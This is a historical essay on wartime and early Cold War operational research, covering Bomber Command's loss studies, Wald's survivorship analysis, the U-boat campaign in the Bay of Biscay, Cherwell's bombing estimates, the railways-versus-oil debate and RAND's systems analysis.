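The ratio might have been different over Germany. A damaged bomber there had farther to fly home, which would make more collisions lethal. But its crew also had more reason to try to get it home, because a crew over England could bail out safely and let the aircraft crash. Dyson could not measure either effect, and since they worked in opposite directions, he ignored both.

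Seven is also a small number. Under a Poisson distribution, a true average anywhere from about three to 14 could easily produce seven cases, which puts the loss rate from collisions between 0.03 and 0.14 per cent. The conclusion would hold even if the error were much larger. To cause even half of a 5 per cent loss rate, about 750 collisions would have had to be lethal, or more than 100 for each bomber pair that got home.

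The official history disagrees with Dyson about the method, stating that collisions over Britain were too few, and happened in conditions too different, to help at all. The section's reports put the loss from collisions at no more than 0.2 per cent of sorties, and a later one at no more than 0.25 per cent. These are upper limits, so they do not contradict the figure of 0.07 per cent. Late in the war, when bombers often flew over liberated territory and collisions were easier to study, the section concluded that 64 per cent of aircraft colliding over enemy territory had gone missing. Dyson's ratio implies 75 per cent, which is close given that it came from collisions over Britain.

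A low collision rate alone does not show that a denser stream is safer. Doubling the density would double each bomber's collision risk, adding 0.07 of a percentage point to the loss rate. If fighters accounted for 3.5 points of the 5 percent loss rate, a 2 percent reduction in losses to fighters would offset that increase. Harris ordered the bombers to fly closer together.

Crews also had to be persuaded to stay in the stream. Dyson's first job had been to draw pictures for them of Window, the metal-coated paper strips that bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The pictures showed the cloud of strips trailing through the stream, so that crews could see the protection they would lose by flying home alone. The section also studied the risk of bombs hitting aircraft lower in the stream, and found that they would destroy aircraft on no more than 0.1 per cent of sorties.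 Headquarters sent that report to its flying groups. According to the Air Ministry, it calmed fears and made it easier for the staff to insist on tighter streams.

### When experience stopped helping

The crews were right about another danger. Monica, a radar in the bomber's tail, squealed over the intercom when an aircraft approached from behind. It gave so many false alarms that crews usually switched it off. Smeed asked Dyson whether Monica saved lives. This was hard to tell because the command had fitted it mostly to Halifaxes, bombers that had higher loss rates than Lancasters but flew on less dangerous raids.

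Dyson compared only aircraft of the same type on the same raid. Suppose 100 Lancasters attack a city, 40 of them with Monica, and five fail to return. If the device makes no difference, two of the five should have carried it, on average. If only one did, the raid scores minus one. Dyson added up the scores from many raids and compared the total with the scatter expected from chance alone. The total was slightly positive but well within that scatter, so Monica had no detectable effect on losses.

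He then used the same method to study the effect of experience. The command told crews that they would be safer once they had got through their first few operations. This mattered for morale, since only about a quarter of crews completed a tour of 30. Dyson found that experienced crews were lost at the same rate as new ones. Even if crews learned nothing, one would expect the weaker ones to be lost first and the rest to survive at a higher rate, so the lack of any difference is striking. Dyson wrote that the command never accepted the result.

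He and the official history appear to conflict on this point. According to the Air Ministry's account, the section repeatedly found that inexperience was the major cause of losses. In the autumn of 1942 it studied missing Halifax pilots and found that those who had made fewer than three trips as second pilot or on beginners' operations lasted about two raids on main targets, while those who had made six lasted about eight. The command responded by giving every Halifax pilot more practice before his first main raid.

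The passages from Dyson's *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) reproduced in 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* offer a way to reconcile the two. In them, Dyson wrote that an earlier study by the section had found that experience helped, and that this benefit, present in 1942, had disappeared by 1944. The studies also measured different things. A pilot might gain a lot from six preparatory trips but very little from his twentieth raid. The Halifax study also had a weakness, because it averaged only pilots who had gone missing and left out those still flying.

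A commander might have accepted Dyson's result and still not wanted to announce it to men with one chance in four of finishing their tour. The greater harm in ignoring the result was missing a clue to why bombers were being lost. If skill no longer helped, something was probably killing crews before they could use it. Dyson blamed the section, and himself in particular, for not following up on this.

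### The proposal to remove the turrets

Dyson and Smeed drew one practical conclusion, that Bomber Command should take two gun turrets out of each bomber and reduce the crew from seven to five. Turrets were heavy and caused drag, and they estimated that a bomber without them would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. The guns gave little protection because gunners rarely saw the fighter that shot them down. Smeed regularly interviewed men who had escaped back to England after being shot down. Most said they had seen no fighter and had no warning before the cannon fire hit them.

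Suppose a bomber cruises at 200 miles an hour and covers 1,000 miles over defended territory. Flying 50 miles an hour faster would cut its exposure from five hours to four. If losses fell in proportion, they would drop from 5 per cent to 4. With crews of five instead of seven, 20 men would go down for every 100 bombers sent, instead of 35. Much of that saving would come from the smaller crews alone. With five men per bomber, the loss rate would have to rise from 5 to 7 per cent for 35 men to go down.

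There was some evidence that better-performing bombers were less likely to be lost. *The Halifax and Lancaster in Canadian Service* (Stephen Harris, 2006) cites a research section report covering the period up to October 1942. Night fighters made contact with Lancasters twice as often as with Halifaxes, but only 15 per cent of those contacts became attacks, compared with 67 per cent for the less manoeuvrable Halifax. Lancasters therefore suffered fewer than half as many attacks, and their loss rate was about half as high. However, the section learned of interceptions largely from crews who returned, so its figures largely omit attacks that destroyed the bomber.

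There were also practical reasons to keep the guns. Guns may deter an attacker without hitting him. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, quotes a German crew that fought above Berlin in August 1943. The crew fired on three bombers, but other bombers' gunners were shooting at them and they "were not able to make careful attacks". Gunners also acted as lookouts, and their warnings gave pilots a chance to turn away. If German pilots learned that British bombers had no rear guns, they could take their time attacking. An extra 50 miles an hour would have made a bomber harder to catch, but many fighters would still have caught it.

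However, one of the section's own studies had cast doubt on whether gunfire deterred fighters. No. 5 Group shared the widespread belief that it did and told its gunners to fire first. The section compared No. 5 Group with No. 1 Group over eight months and concluded that firing too readily increased the risk of attack and caused bombers to damage one another.

But Dyson and Smeed had no comparison of bombers with and without turrets. A comparison of that kind had shown that merchant ships' guns were worth having in the Mediterranean. Dyson and Smeed had shown that experience did not help and inferred that gunners did not either, but novice and expert gunners could have been equally useful.

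From the autumn of 1942, Bomber Command stripped surplus equipment from Halifaxes to improve their performance, and some squadrons also removed the bulky turret on top of the fuselage. Several other changes happened at about the same time, so the loss rates do not isolate the effect of removing turrets. Harris, who led the command, could see that removing guns made a bomber fly better, but he thought it a disgraceful way to improve one. In September 1943 he complained that the Halifax had reached even its "mediocre performance" only by being disarmed, and the next day he listed "partial disarmament (!)" among its so-called improvements.

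The command could have run a proper trial of removing turrets, as it did with a de-icing paste. Half the force spread the paste on every leading edge and the other half only on the control surfaces, and losses did not differ. A turret trial would have taken more work. Distinguishing a 4 per cent loss rate from 5 per cent takes roughly 3,400 sorties in each group, or about nine raids by nearly 800 bombers, though a fall from 5 to 3 per cent would have shown up in about two. One modified Lancaster would have been enough to measure the speed. But faster bombers would have had to start later to stay with the stream, and fighters might have attacked the slower ones instead, making the change look better than it would be for the whole force.

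### Guns that fired upwards

The analysts did not know that many German fighters carried *Schräge Musik*, guns mounted to fire steeply upwards. The pilot flew underneath a bomber, where he could see it against the sky and its crew could not see him, and fired into it.

Analysts who knew about *Schräge Musik* would have had more reason to call the existing turrets useless, but less reason to think removing them was the best answer. Gunners who could not see or hit a fighter beneath them were no use against it, however skilled they were. The weapon explains both the experience finding and why some men never saw what hit them. But there were other remedies, which Dyson and Smeed had not considered. A crew that knew about the guns could have watched the space underneath or banked occasionally to look there. The command could have moved a gun instead of removing two. On the Halifax it had done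 the opposite, replacing draughty gun positions underneath with a turret on top.

Attacks from below predated these guns. The German crew over Berlin already normally approached from behind and below, and attacking in a dive was new to them.

Dyson's recollections differ on what the section knew. In his 1979 book, he wrote that it had a theory called "Upward-Firing Guns" to explain why experience no longer helped. In a 1998 interview, *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, he said that the scientists discovered the guns only after the war and that missing them was "our own stupidity". In a 2006 essay, he wrote that they learned of the guns too late to counter them. Perhaps someone suggested the idea during the war and nobody pursued it.

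### What Dickins told Harris

According to Dyson, the turret proposal went no further than Basil Dickins, the head of the section, who "never had the courage to push the issue seriously" with Harris. If he had, Dyson thought, Harris might have listened and thousands of men might have lived. This is a case of withheld advice, and the number of lives is an untested guess. The Air Ministry's chapter on Bomber Command describes dozens of the section's studies but doesn't mention the proposal. It does describe a more modest recommendation, that the rear turret carry 3,000 rounds instead of the 10,000 it could hold, because the scientists found that 2,000 were enough for 99 per cent of its combats.

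Dickins would have been asking Harris to give up guns that Harris was trying to improve. *Bomber Harris, not a happy man (3)* (Knifton, 2020) reports that the RAF ordered 600 Rose turrets, with heavier American machine guns, in June 1944, but had fitted only 180 by the end of the war. Harris accused the people responsible of "an extraordinary disregard for Bomber Command's requirements".

In Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, recorded in 1998, Dyson called Dickins "a very spineless character". He compared Dickins unfavourably with Blackett, who was famous and had a university post to go back to, so he could threaten to resign. The admirals also respected Blackett as a former naval officer. Dickins was a career civil servant and had much more to lose by bringing his commander bad news. In Dyson's account, Dickins gave Harris information but avoided giving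 advice. Dyson once saw him look at a plot of bombs dropped on Frankfurt, notice how few had landed inside the three-mile circle, and tell a sergeant to draw a five-mile circle before the plot went to Harris.

The official history contradicts Dyson's broader charge that Dickins never raised serious questions about tactics. The section had long worried that the raids were too predictable. It sent headquarters a memorandum recommending that the command split its bombers into small forces or send them by widely separated routes, and that it stop marking the route with flares. Headquarters saw the merit but wanted to be sure that the old tactics no longer worked. Many crews died before Harris ordered the change early in 1944, after several bad nights. The loss rate then declined steadily, except on two raids that March that did not follow the new tactics, when the command lost 72 of 791 bombers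 over Berlin and 94 of 795 at Nuremberg.

The section also told Harris that dodging anti-aircraft fire over the target did not make a bomber less likely to be hit. He passed this on to every group in May 1943, though he already doubted the value of dodging and had asked for the study. Wakelam (2006) examines the section's major investigations in *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* and argues that Harris relied on its advice for many important decisions and was more flexible than historians usually acknowledge.

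Neither account is neutral. The official history relies on the sections' own accounts, and Dyson was a very junior analyst who would not normally have heard what Dickins said to Harris. Still, the two agree more than their tone suggests. Dickins could press Harris on how to fly the raids, but plausibly would not press him on the gunners or on whether to bomb cities at all. Dyson, in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, thought Blackett would have done so, though Harris might not have kept someone like Blackett on his staff afterward.

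### Damage on the aircraft that returned

The section had a team that recorded damage to returning bombers, and from February 1943 it had trained engineers in each group to inspect the worst cases. Such records are easy to misread. Suppose that fighters hit 200 bombers once each, half in the engines and half in the fuselage:

| Part hit | Bombers hit | Returned | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 100 | 40 | 60 |
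| Fuselage | 100 | 95 | 5 |

An inspector on the airfield sees 95 holes in the fuselages of returning bombers and 40 in their engines. The holes mostly show where a bomber can take a hit and still fly home. Armour around the engines could save up to 60 bombers, compared with at most five for armour on the fuselages.

The section sometimes found ways round this problem. It could not count British bombers that had burned over Germany, so it looked at German bombers that had crashed in Britain and found that about a quarter had fallen in flames. The scientists suspected that a single shot could ignite the vapour in a half-empty fuel tank. Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment fired one incendiary round into each of two such tanks, and both exploded. Bomber Command accepted the advice because anyone could understand the test, and in April 1943 it demanded a system to fill the tanks with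 nitrogen. The first aircraft to have the system flew on operations a year later, but it proved defective and crews got almost no benefit from it before the war ended.

Other work was more exposed to the error. Early in 1944 the section advised against armoured clothing for crews. In returning bombers, anti-aircraft fire had wounded or killed only one man for every 1,013 individual flights, and the section estimated that jackets would prevent about one moderate or slight injury per thousand. It also reasoned that few bombers could have been lost because the pilot was hit. But a bomber with a dead pilot was among the least likely to return and be counted. The jackets were heavy and tiring, so the advice may well have been right, but the casualty figures made the case against them look stronger than it was.

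Abraham Wald worked out the mathematics in 1943 for the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University in New York. One of his examples has 400 aircraft, of which 20 are lost. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Wald assumed that only hits bring aircraft down and, in the simplest version, that each hit leaves the same chance *q* of surviving it. The 32 that returned with one hit are then the surviving fraction *q* of a larger group, which must have numbered 32/*q*. The 20 with two hits come from a group of 20/*q*², and so on. Together these groups must account for the 80 aircraft that did not come home unhit:

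32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution, which doesn't require examining any wrecks, is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down.

To compare parts of the aircraft, Wald also needed to know how hits were distributed across all the bombers, including those lost, for instance in proportion to each part's exposed area. The chance of surviving a hit on one part is then the overall chance of survival, multiplied by that part's share of the holes in returning bombers and divided by its expected share of all hits. In the table above, 135 of 200 bombers survive, or 67.5 per cent. Engines have 30 per cent of the holes but took half the hits, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 67.5 × 30/50, or about 40 per cent, which is correct. The result depends heavily on the assumption about where hits land. If fighters had hit engines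 less often, engines would also have few holes, and there would be no reason to add armour to them.

In the popular version of the story, officers want to armour the parts with the most holes, Wald tells them to armour the parts with none, and they follow his advice. The beginning has some support, since W. Allen Wallis, who had directed Wald's group, recalled in 1980 that the services were inclined to protect the places where returning aircraft had the most hits. The evidence for the ending is much weaker. Wald's memoranda contain methods and worked examples but do not report that any armour was moved, and the usual retellings include neither an order to modify aircraft nor a comparison of losses before and after. Wald's reasoning is correct, but the story is weak evidence that officers took counterintuitive advice.

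In a British version of the story, quoted by the blog Isegoria, Bomber Command surveys its returning aircraft and Blackett's team recommends armouring the untouched areas. The passage cites no wartime record, and the official history's account of the damage studies includes no such recommendation. The team that carried out those studies worked for Dickins, not Blackett. Dyson, who worked at Bomber Command from 1943, said that his section had "absolutely no communication with Blackett".

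## Calculations used to choose between bombing campaigns

Scientists at Coastal Command and Bomber Command mostly advised on how to use the aircraft their commands already had. From 1942, some also advised on how many aircraft each campaign should get. Setting depth charges to explode at 25 feet took few resources from other campaigns, but a long-range bomber hunting U-boats was unavailable to bomb Germany. The advisers now disagreed with one another, and the ministers and generals who had to choose between them could seldom check the calculations.

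### Counting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay

U-boats sailing from western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. Under water they ran on batteries, which they recharged with their diesel engines on the surface. Stephen Raushenbush, an American economist whom the US Navy sent to London in December 1942, studied a captured boat to find out how long recharging left it exposed. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he estimated that a boat could go about 51 miles submerged, at less than two knots, before it needed about seven hours on the surface. The zone that aircraft patrolled was about 200 miles deep, so every boat had to surface somewhere inside it.

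E. J. Williams, the physicist behind the shallow depth-charge setting, had already worked out how many boats a given amount of flying should find. He set out the equation in two reports in 1942:

sightings = speed × hours × search width × U-boats per unit area

The distance flown (speed times hours) multiplied by the search width gives the area swept, and multiplying that by the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile gives the expected sightings. The search width is the width of the strip in which a perfect searcher would have found the same number of boats. It differs from how far a lookout can see because crews miss some boats and others dive first.

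*U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue 1990) gives figures from which the search width of Coastal Command's aircraft can be calculated. The searchable part of the Bay covered 130,000 square miles, and in March 1943 it held an average of 11.45 U-boats, or one per 11,400 square miles. Coastal Command flew 4,600 hours that month, which at 150 knots comes to 690,000 miles. At that density, a strip one mile wide and 690,000 miles long would contain about 61 boats. Crews sighted 42, so their search width was about 0.7 miles.

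| Month in 1943 | Hours flown | Average U-boats in the Bay | Sightings | Implied search width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4,600 | 11.5 | 42 | 0.7 miles |
| May | 5,350 | 11.4 | 98 | 1.4 miles |
| August | 7,000 | 5.5 | 7 | 0.16 miles |

A planner who used March's search width in the equation for May would have predicted 48 sightings, half the actual number. Between those months, more aircraft had received a radar that the U-boats could not detect, and Admiral Dönitz had ordered his captains to surface by day and fight. In August he sent them back under water. (These figures count every boat in the Bay, so hiding under water reduces the search width, whereas it would have reduced the density in Williams's method, which counted only surfaced boats.) The equation was therefore a good way to measure what had changed, but a forecast also required a guess about what the Germans would do next.

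Coastal Command's scientists knew the number of boats fairly well, because the Admiralty could estimate the traffic from radio bearings and other intelligence. Planners expected 42 boats to cross the patrol zone during a trial of just over a week in March 1943, and 41 did.

### The request for 190 bombers

Williams wanted a "balanced force". If aircraft hunted only by day, U-boats could surface at night, so Coastal Command needed enough aircraft with radar and searchlights to make surfacing dangerous day and night. By early 1943 he and Blackett were at the Admiralty, which proposed a plan for 260 aircraft in the Bay, 190 of them additional. Raushenbush, who had used their data, also arrived at 260. Of 150 U-boats crossing each month, Williams forecast that 22 would be sunk and Raushenbush forecast 25.

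Raushenbush expected each aircraft to fly 7.5 sorties a month and the whole force to attack each boat 1.8 times, making 270 attacks, of which 25, or 9 per cent, would be lethal. That rate was only slightly above what Coastal Command had reached by the end of 1942, so the assumption was plausible. But Williams had been too optimistic about the shallow depth charge, which gave a minister some reason to discount his new forecast.

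The proposal reached Churchill's anti-U-boat committee in March 1943. Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), the Prime Minister's scientific adviser, called Raushenbush's version "unduly optimistic". He thought the Germans would very easily build a receiver to detect the new radar, and that the aircraft would do more good protecting convoys, or better still bombing German cities, though he allowed that the proposal might make an interesting experiment. Arthur Harris said that losing 190 bombers would mean suspending the attack on Germany for four months. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected to giving up any bombers on the basis of "a theoretical calculation".

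John Slessor, who would have received the aircraft, also opposed the plan. He had seen the Admiralty's paper only the day before the meeting, and Weapons and Warfare describes him as still annoyed about it 13 years later. He wrote that nobody could forecast a battle, or decide what weapons it needed, "by doing sums", because leadership, morale, courage and skill do not fit into a formula. Yet he worked closely with his own scientists, and his rival paper to the committee contained many calculations.

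Those calculations were a better argument than the slogan. Slessor wanted to put aircraft over convoys that U-boats were known to be threatening. McCue compares wartime estimates of how many merchant ships 100 sorties saved in the second half of 1942. The estimates were about 30 ships for sorties over threatened convoys, five to ten for sorties in the Bay, about three for sorties over convoys chosen without knowing which were in danger, and one or two for bombing the U-boats' bases. Slessor was right to cover the threatened convoys first, but their number was limited, and the estimates give no reason to refuse the Bay more aircraft once those convoys had enough.

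Churchill ruled that the Bay could have more aircraft, but not ones taken from convoys or from the bombing of Germany. The British would ask Washington for them instead. Slessor, who had by then changed his mind, drafted the request for 72 aircraft. The Americans replied on 1 May that the spare aircraft they had predicted did not exist. Coastal Command started its main offensive in April with 131 aircraft, half the number planned.

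### How the forecasts compared with events

From May to July 1943, aircraft sank 24 U-boats in the Bay by McCue's count, while 261 made the crossing. That is 9 per cent; the planners had forecast 15 to 17 per cent for a force twice as large. The Air Ministry gives 28 sunk and 22 damaged up to the first week of August, including attacks by aircraft from Gibraltar and North Africa. The forecasts were good by either count. Raushenbush had warned that too small a force would achieve disproportionately little, but half the force achieved rather more than half the result forecast for the full force.

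The planners had expected the new radar to help aircraft surprise boats on the surface at night. After a few such attacks, Dönitz ordered his captains to stay submerged at night, surface in daylight and shoot back, and aircraft sank them by day instead. His order was a blunder that no equation could have predicted, although the night patrols had provoked it. Once the boats went back to crossing mostly submerged, losses nearly stopped, and in October only one of the 70 boats that crossed was lost. Cherwell was wrong in the other direction, since the Germans did not have a useful receiver for the new radar until October.

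In a later review, McCue judged the predictions for the Bay "more correct than not", which seems fair, but they do not settle whether Churchill should have moved the bombers. The U-boats gave up their main attack on the Atlantic convoys in May 1943, so another 130 aircraft might have been much less useful than the planners had supposed. The calculation also covered only what the aircraft would achieve at sea. Coastal Command's scientists estimated that a very-long-range aircraft protecting convoys saved about 16 ships in its working life. To decide whether to take it from Harris, Churchill also needed to know what it would have achieved over Germany, and Cherwell had given him an estimate of that a year before.

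### Cherwell's estimate of German housing

In March 1942 the bomber offensive was in trouble. The previous summer, photographs of bombing results had alarmed Cherwell, and a civil servant named Butt had examined more than 4,000 of them. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), only one in four of the crews who claimed to have reached their target had come within five miles of it. The army and navy wanted a larger share of the aircraft. According to the Government of Canada, the first raids on Essen that March were unproductive.

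On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a single page of arithmetic. He took from studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns that one ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. The rest followed from production plans:

- 14 sorties × 3 tons ≈ 40 tons of bombs in a bomber's lifetime
- 10,000 bombers built by mid-1943 × 40 tons = 400,000 tons
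- half of that landing on built-up areas = 200,000 tons
- 200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million homeless

Cherwell concluded that most of the about 22 million Germans in the country's 58 largest towns would lose their homes to bombing. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, which reproduces the page, understates this by summarising it as a proposal to destroy about 30 per cent of those towns' housing. The one-third in Cherwell's minute was the share of all Germans who lived in the 58 towns, not the share of housing to be destroyed. He added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives, and that there was little doubt it would break the Germans' spirit.

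Henry Tizard, who had chaired the committee behind Britain's radar defences, disputed the tonnage but did not object in principle to bombing towns. He argued that the factories would not deliver 10,000 bombers in time, that the new navigation aids would come late, and that crews would not put half their bombs on built-up areas. He concluded that the policy could not be decisive by the middle of 1943. Blackett objected that Cherwell had counted the full lifetime bomb load of every bomber due from the factories by that date, even though a bomber delivered in June 1943 would have dropped almost nothing by then.

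The disputed assumption was that 200,000 tons of bombs would land on German towns in about 15 months. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow first told the public about the quarrel in *Science and Government* (1961), part of which is reproduced on Just Quotes. According to Snow, Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate of destruction was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and the post-war survey showed it was ten times too high.

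Tizard and Blackett were much closer to the truth than Cherwell. Bomber Command dropped about 45,000 tons of bombs in 1942 and 157,000 in 1943, so it took until the end of 1943 to drop 200,000 tons on targets of every kind, including the bombs that fell in fields. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team the American government sent to examine the results, estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless. That total covered the whole war and included American bombing, but it was about a third of the number Cherwell had expected the RAF alone to make homeless by mid-1943.

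Even if Cherwell's critics had won the argument about tonnage, Churchill could have answered that the bombers only needed more time. Cherwell's claim that losing their houses would break people's morale was weaker, and he offered little evidence for it beyond signs of strain in Hull. Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal, who had studied Hull and Birmingham for the government, reported about a week after his minute that they had found no panic in either town. The American survey similarly found that morale fell in Germany, but that people under a police state kept working as long as they had the means.

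Noble Frankland, a bomber navigator who later co-wrote the official history of the bombing offensive, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the offensive did very little damage to Germany's ability to wage war before July 1944 and a very great deal afterwards. Bombing towns did achieve something, because the Germans kept guns, fighters and men at home to defend them. But Cherwell had not claimed this benefit, and neither he nor his critics had estimated it.

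### Railways or oil

By early 1944 the Allies had enough bombers to seriously damage almost any target, and had to decide what to hit before the Normandy landings. Zuckerman had surveyed the results of bombing in Sicily in 1943 and then became scientific adviser to Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces for the invasion. He thought the bombing in Italy had shown that cutting railway track did little, because gangs could mend it in hours, but that wrecking the centres where the railway kept and repaired its locomotives and sorted its wagons reduced what the whole network could carry. He proposed attacking more than 70 such centres in France and Belgium over about three months, so that the Germans could not bring up reinforcements faster than the Allies could land them.

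The American economists in London thought attacking railways was a poor use of bombers. They worked in the Enemy Objectives Unit, which chose targets for the US air forces. Rostow, who was a member, describes the unit's quarrels in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*. They argued that a railway has a great deal of spare capacity and that military trains were a small part of the traffic, so the Germans would stop carrying civilians and freight long before they stopped carrying tanks. The unit preferred to attack oil plants, which were fewer and harder to replace, because tanks and aircraft could not move without fuel.

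Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, took up the oil plan partly because German fighters would have to defend the oil plants, and his escorts could then shoot them down. He doubted that the fighters would defend French marshalling yards.

Harris opposed the railway plan. He said his crews could not carry it out because a city was the smallest target they could reliably hit at night, and that a pause in the raids on cities would give Germany time to recover. Portal had him try it, and in March 1944 Bomber Command attacked a handful of French railway centres, beginning with Trappes, near Paris. The raids did heavy damage, and within a few nights they had shown that his crews could bomb more accurately than he had predicted.

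Churchill objected instead to the risk to civilians. Early estimates suggested that the raids might kill tens of thousands of people in France and Belgium, and he feared that France would not forgive it. He pressed for a limit of 10,000 dead and took the matter to President Roosevelt, who declined to overrule the generals. The raids before the landings killed roughly 12,000 people, far fewer than the first estimates, partly because planners dropped some targets in crowded districts and warned people living near others to leave.

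Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose the railway plan on 25 March. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* (2010), he did so because it seemed to offer quicker results.

### What the bombing did to German movement

French rail traffic fell to about 40 per cent of its January level by the week of the landings, and kept falling. German divisions that should have reached Normandy in days took weeks. Many left the railway far from the front and continued by road, which wore out their tanks and used up fuel.

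It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Zuckerman's plan. In May fighter-bombers had also begun to destroy the bridges over the Seine and shoot up trains, while the French Resistance sabotaged lines and locomotives. Rostow and his colleagues had favoured attacking bridges to cut off the battlefield, and those attacks used a small fraction of the number of bombs dropped on the railway centres. Supporters of Zuckerman's plan replied that a network already short of engines and repair shops could not work round a broken bridge. Both effects are plausible, but because the campaigns overlapped, the traffic figures do not show how much each contributed.

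Eisenhower also let Spaatz begin the oil campaign he wanted, with attacks on some of Germany's synthetic oil plants in May. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that these plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The German air force soon lacked the fuel to train its pilots properly.

An oil campaign that started in March might have shortened the war but still done little to keep German reinforcements away from the beaches in June. The Germans had fuel stocks in France, and a fall in output would not stop their tanks until those stocks ran out. The fall in output is therefore not enough to show that Spaatz was right and that Eisenhower wasted two months.

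Experts have disagreed about which bombing targets did most to defeat Germany, even with access to German records. The American survey called the later attack on transport inside Germany the decisive blow to the economy. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites one historian who reached a similar view from railway records, because trains carried almost all of Germany's coal, though he thought the wartime planners' reasons were weak. It also cites an official historian of British intelligence who concluded from intercepted signals that oil had been the best target, and an American planner who still believed the target should have been electricity.

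Some of the people who evaluated the bombing had taken part in the debate over which campaign to choose. Zuckerman led the unit that examined the results in France, and that unit then became part of the British survey of the whole bombing campaign. He knew the subject better than almost anyone, but he was also assessing his own advice.

### How Churchill and Eisenhower chose

Churchill had known Cherwell for about 20 years and relied on him to condense technical papers into something he could read quickly. Cherwell had also earned some of Churchill's trust by exposing how badly the bombers were missing their targets. However, his minute on housing arrived six weeks after the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians. The minute supported Churchill's existing policy, and the people who found the errors in it were outside Churchill's circle.

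The government asked a judge, John Singleton, for a second opinion on what bombing could achieve over the next 18 months. He took evidence from all sides and reported in May 1942 that he hoped for good results but did not think bombing alone would be decisive. As a judge, he was used to hearing experts contradict each other, but he had no way to find out whether half the bombs would hit a town. The government could have asked Cherwell and Tizard to write down how many tons they expected to land on German towns by the end of the summer, then compared their predictions with the tonnage that landed. That would have settled the tonnage dispute by autumn, though not the question of morale.

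Eisenhower could not judge the economics of railways or oil either. He trusted his deputy, Arthur Tedder, much as Churchill trusted Cherwell. Tedder backed the railway plan and had commanded the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean while Zuckerman was working there. But Eisenhower also had an invasion date to meet, and at the meeting on 25 March an official who favoured oil conceded that the Germans would not feel the loss for four or five months, because they had stored fuel in the west. After that, Eisenhower did not need to decide whose model of the German economy was better. He said that the railway plan only had to reduce German movement, however slightly, provided that nobody could offer an alternative.

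This rule was sensible for someone who had to get an army ashore in early June, but it would have been a bad one for Churchill in 1942 or 1943, when almost any use of a bomber did Germany some harm and the Admiralty had an alternative ready.

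## RAND's models of a future nuclear war

The analysts who advised the US Air Force on a nuclear war with the Soviet Union could not test their advice in combat. In the Second World War, even startling advice was usually tested in combat within months. When Harris claimed that night crews could not hit a railway yard, Portal could check by sending them to bomb a few. Bunk, a history website, describes scientists who proposed removing the armour from B-29 bombers in the Pacific to make them faster. This went against doctrine, but more of the bombers returned once the armour was removed.

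To compare two fleets of bombers for a nuclear war, analysts had to estimate how many fighters the Soviets would have, how often those fighters would find a bomber in the dark, and how many atomic bombs the Soviets would use against American airfields. Even if the arithmetic was perfect, the answer could depend on one bad guess. Officers had no better figures, but they could ask where a number came from, look for something the analysts had left out, and compare the conclusion with their own experience of a slower war with much smaller bombs.

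### Paxson's cheap bombers

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) reports that Paxson's team finished it in the rush after Americans learned, in September 1949, that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb years earlier than expected. The study covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Hopes at RAND were high, and the head of its mathematics department had argued in 1947 that because scientific methods had worked on small, isolated parts of warfare, they might work on warfare as a whole.

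Paxson's team looked for the force that would do the most damage for the money. By most accounts, the answer was a large fleet of cheap turboprop bombers, slower than the jets the Air Force wanted. Cheap bombers do well in such a calculation because they can overwhelm the defences. In an invented example, a budget buys either 200 jets or 500 turboprops. The defences shoot down 80 of the jets or, because turboprops are easier to catch, 300 of the turboprops. That leaves 120 jets or 200 turboprops to reach their targets, so the turboprops do two-thirds more damage for the same money, but 220 more crews are lost.

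Air Force officers thought the recommendation was absurd, in large part because of the lost crews. A calculation in dollars counts a dead crew as the cost of training a replacement. Many of the officers had flown bombers, and they doubted that anyone could run an air force that planned to lose three-fifths of its crews in one raid.

Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) acknowledged in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that most of RAND's formal campaign analyses had also ignored the exact timing of each strike, although the Air Force clearly gave it great weight.

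The Air Force did not buy the turboprops, and it was probably right. In October 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many propeller-driven B-29s over Korea that the Air Force stopped sending them in daylight. These losses suggest that a fleet of slow bombers might have aged badly, though they don't refute the calculation, which already expected heavy losses.

Hounshell calls the underlying difficulty the "specification problem". RAND's researchers could not be sure that anyone could find an optimum for something as large and uncertain as a global nuclear war. They also faced the criterion problem, which is how to choose the measure for comparing options. Running 400,000 combinations did not help with that choice, because the team scored all of them by the same measure.

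The failure strengthened the position of people at RAND, many of them economists, who wanted to compare a few carefully designed alternatives and see how the results changed with the assumptions. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that systems analyses at that time could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. A RAND lecture on method, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, ranked working the model well below asking fruitful questions, inventing alternatives and interpreting results.

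### Why bases near the Soviet Union looked efficient

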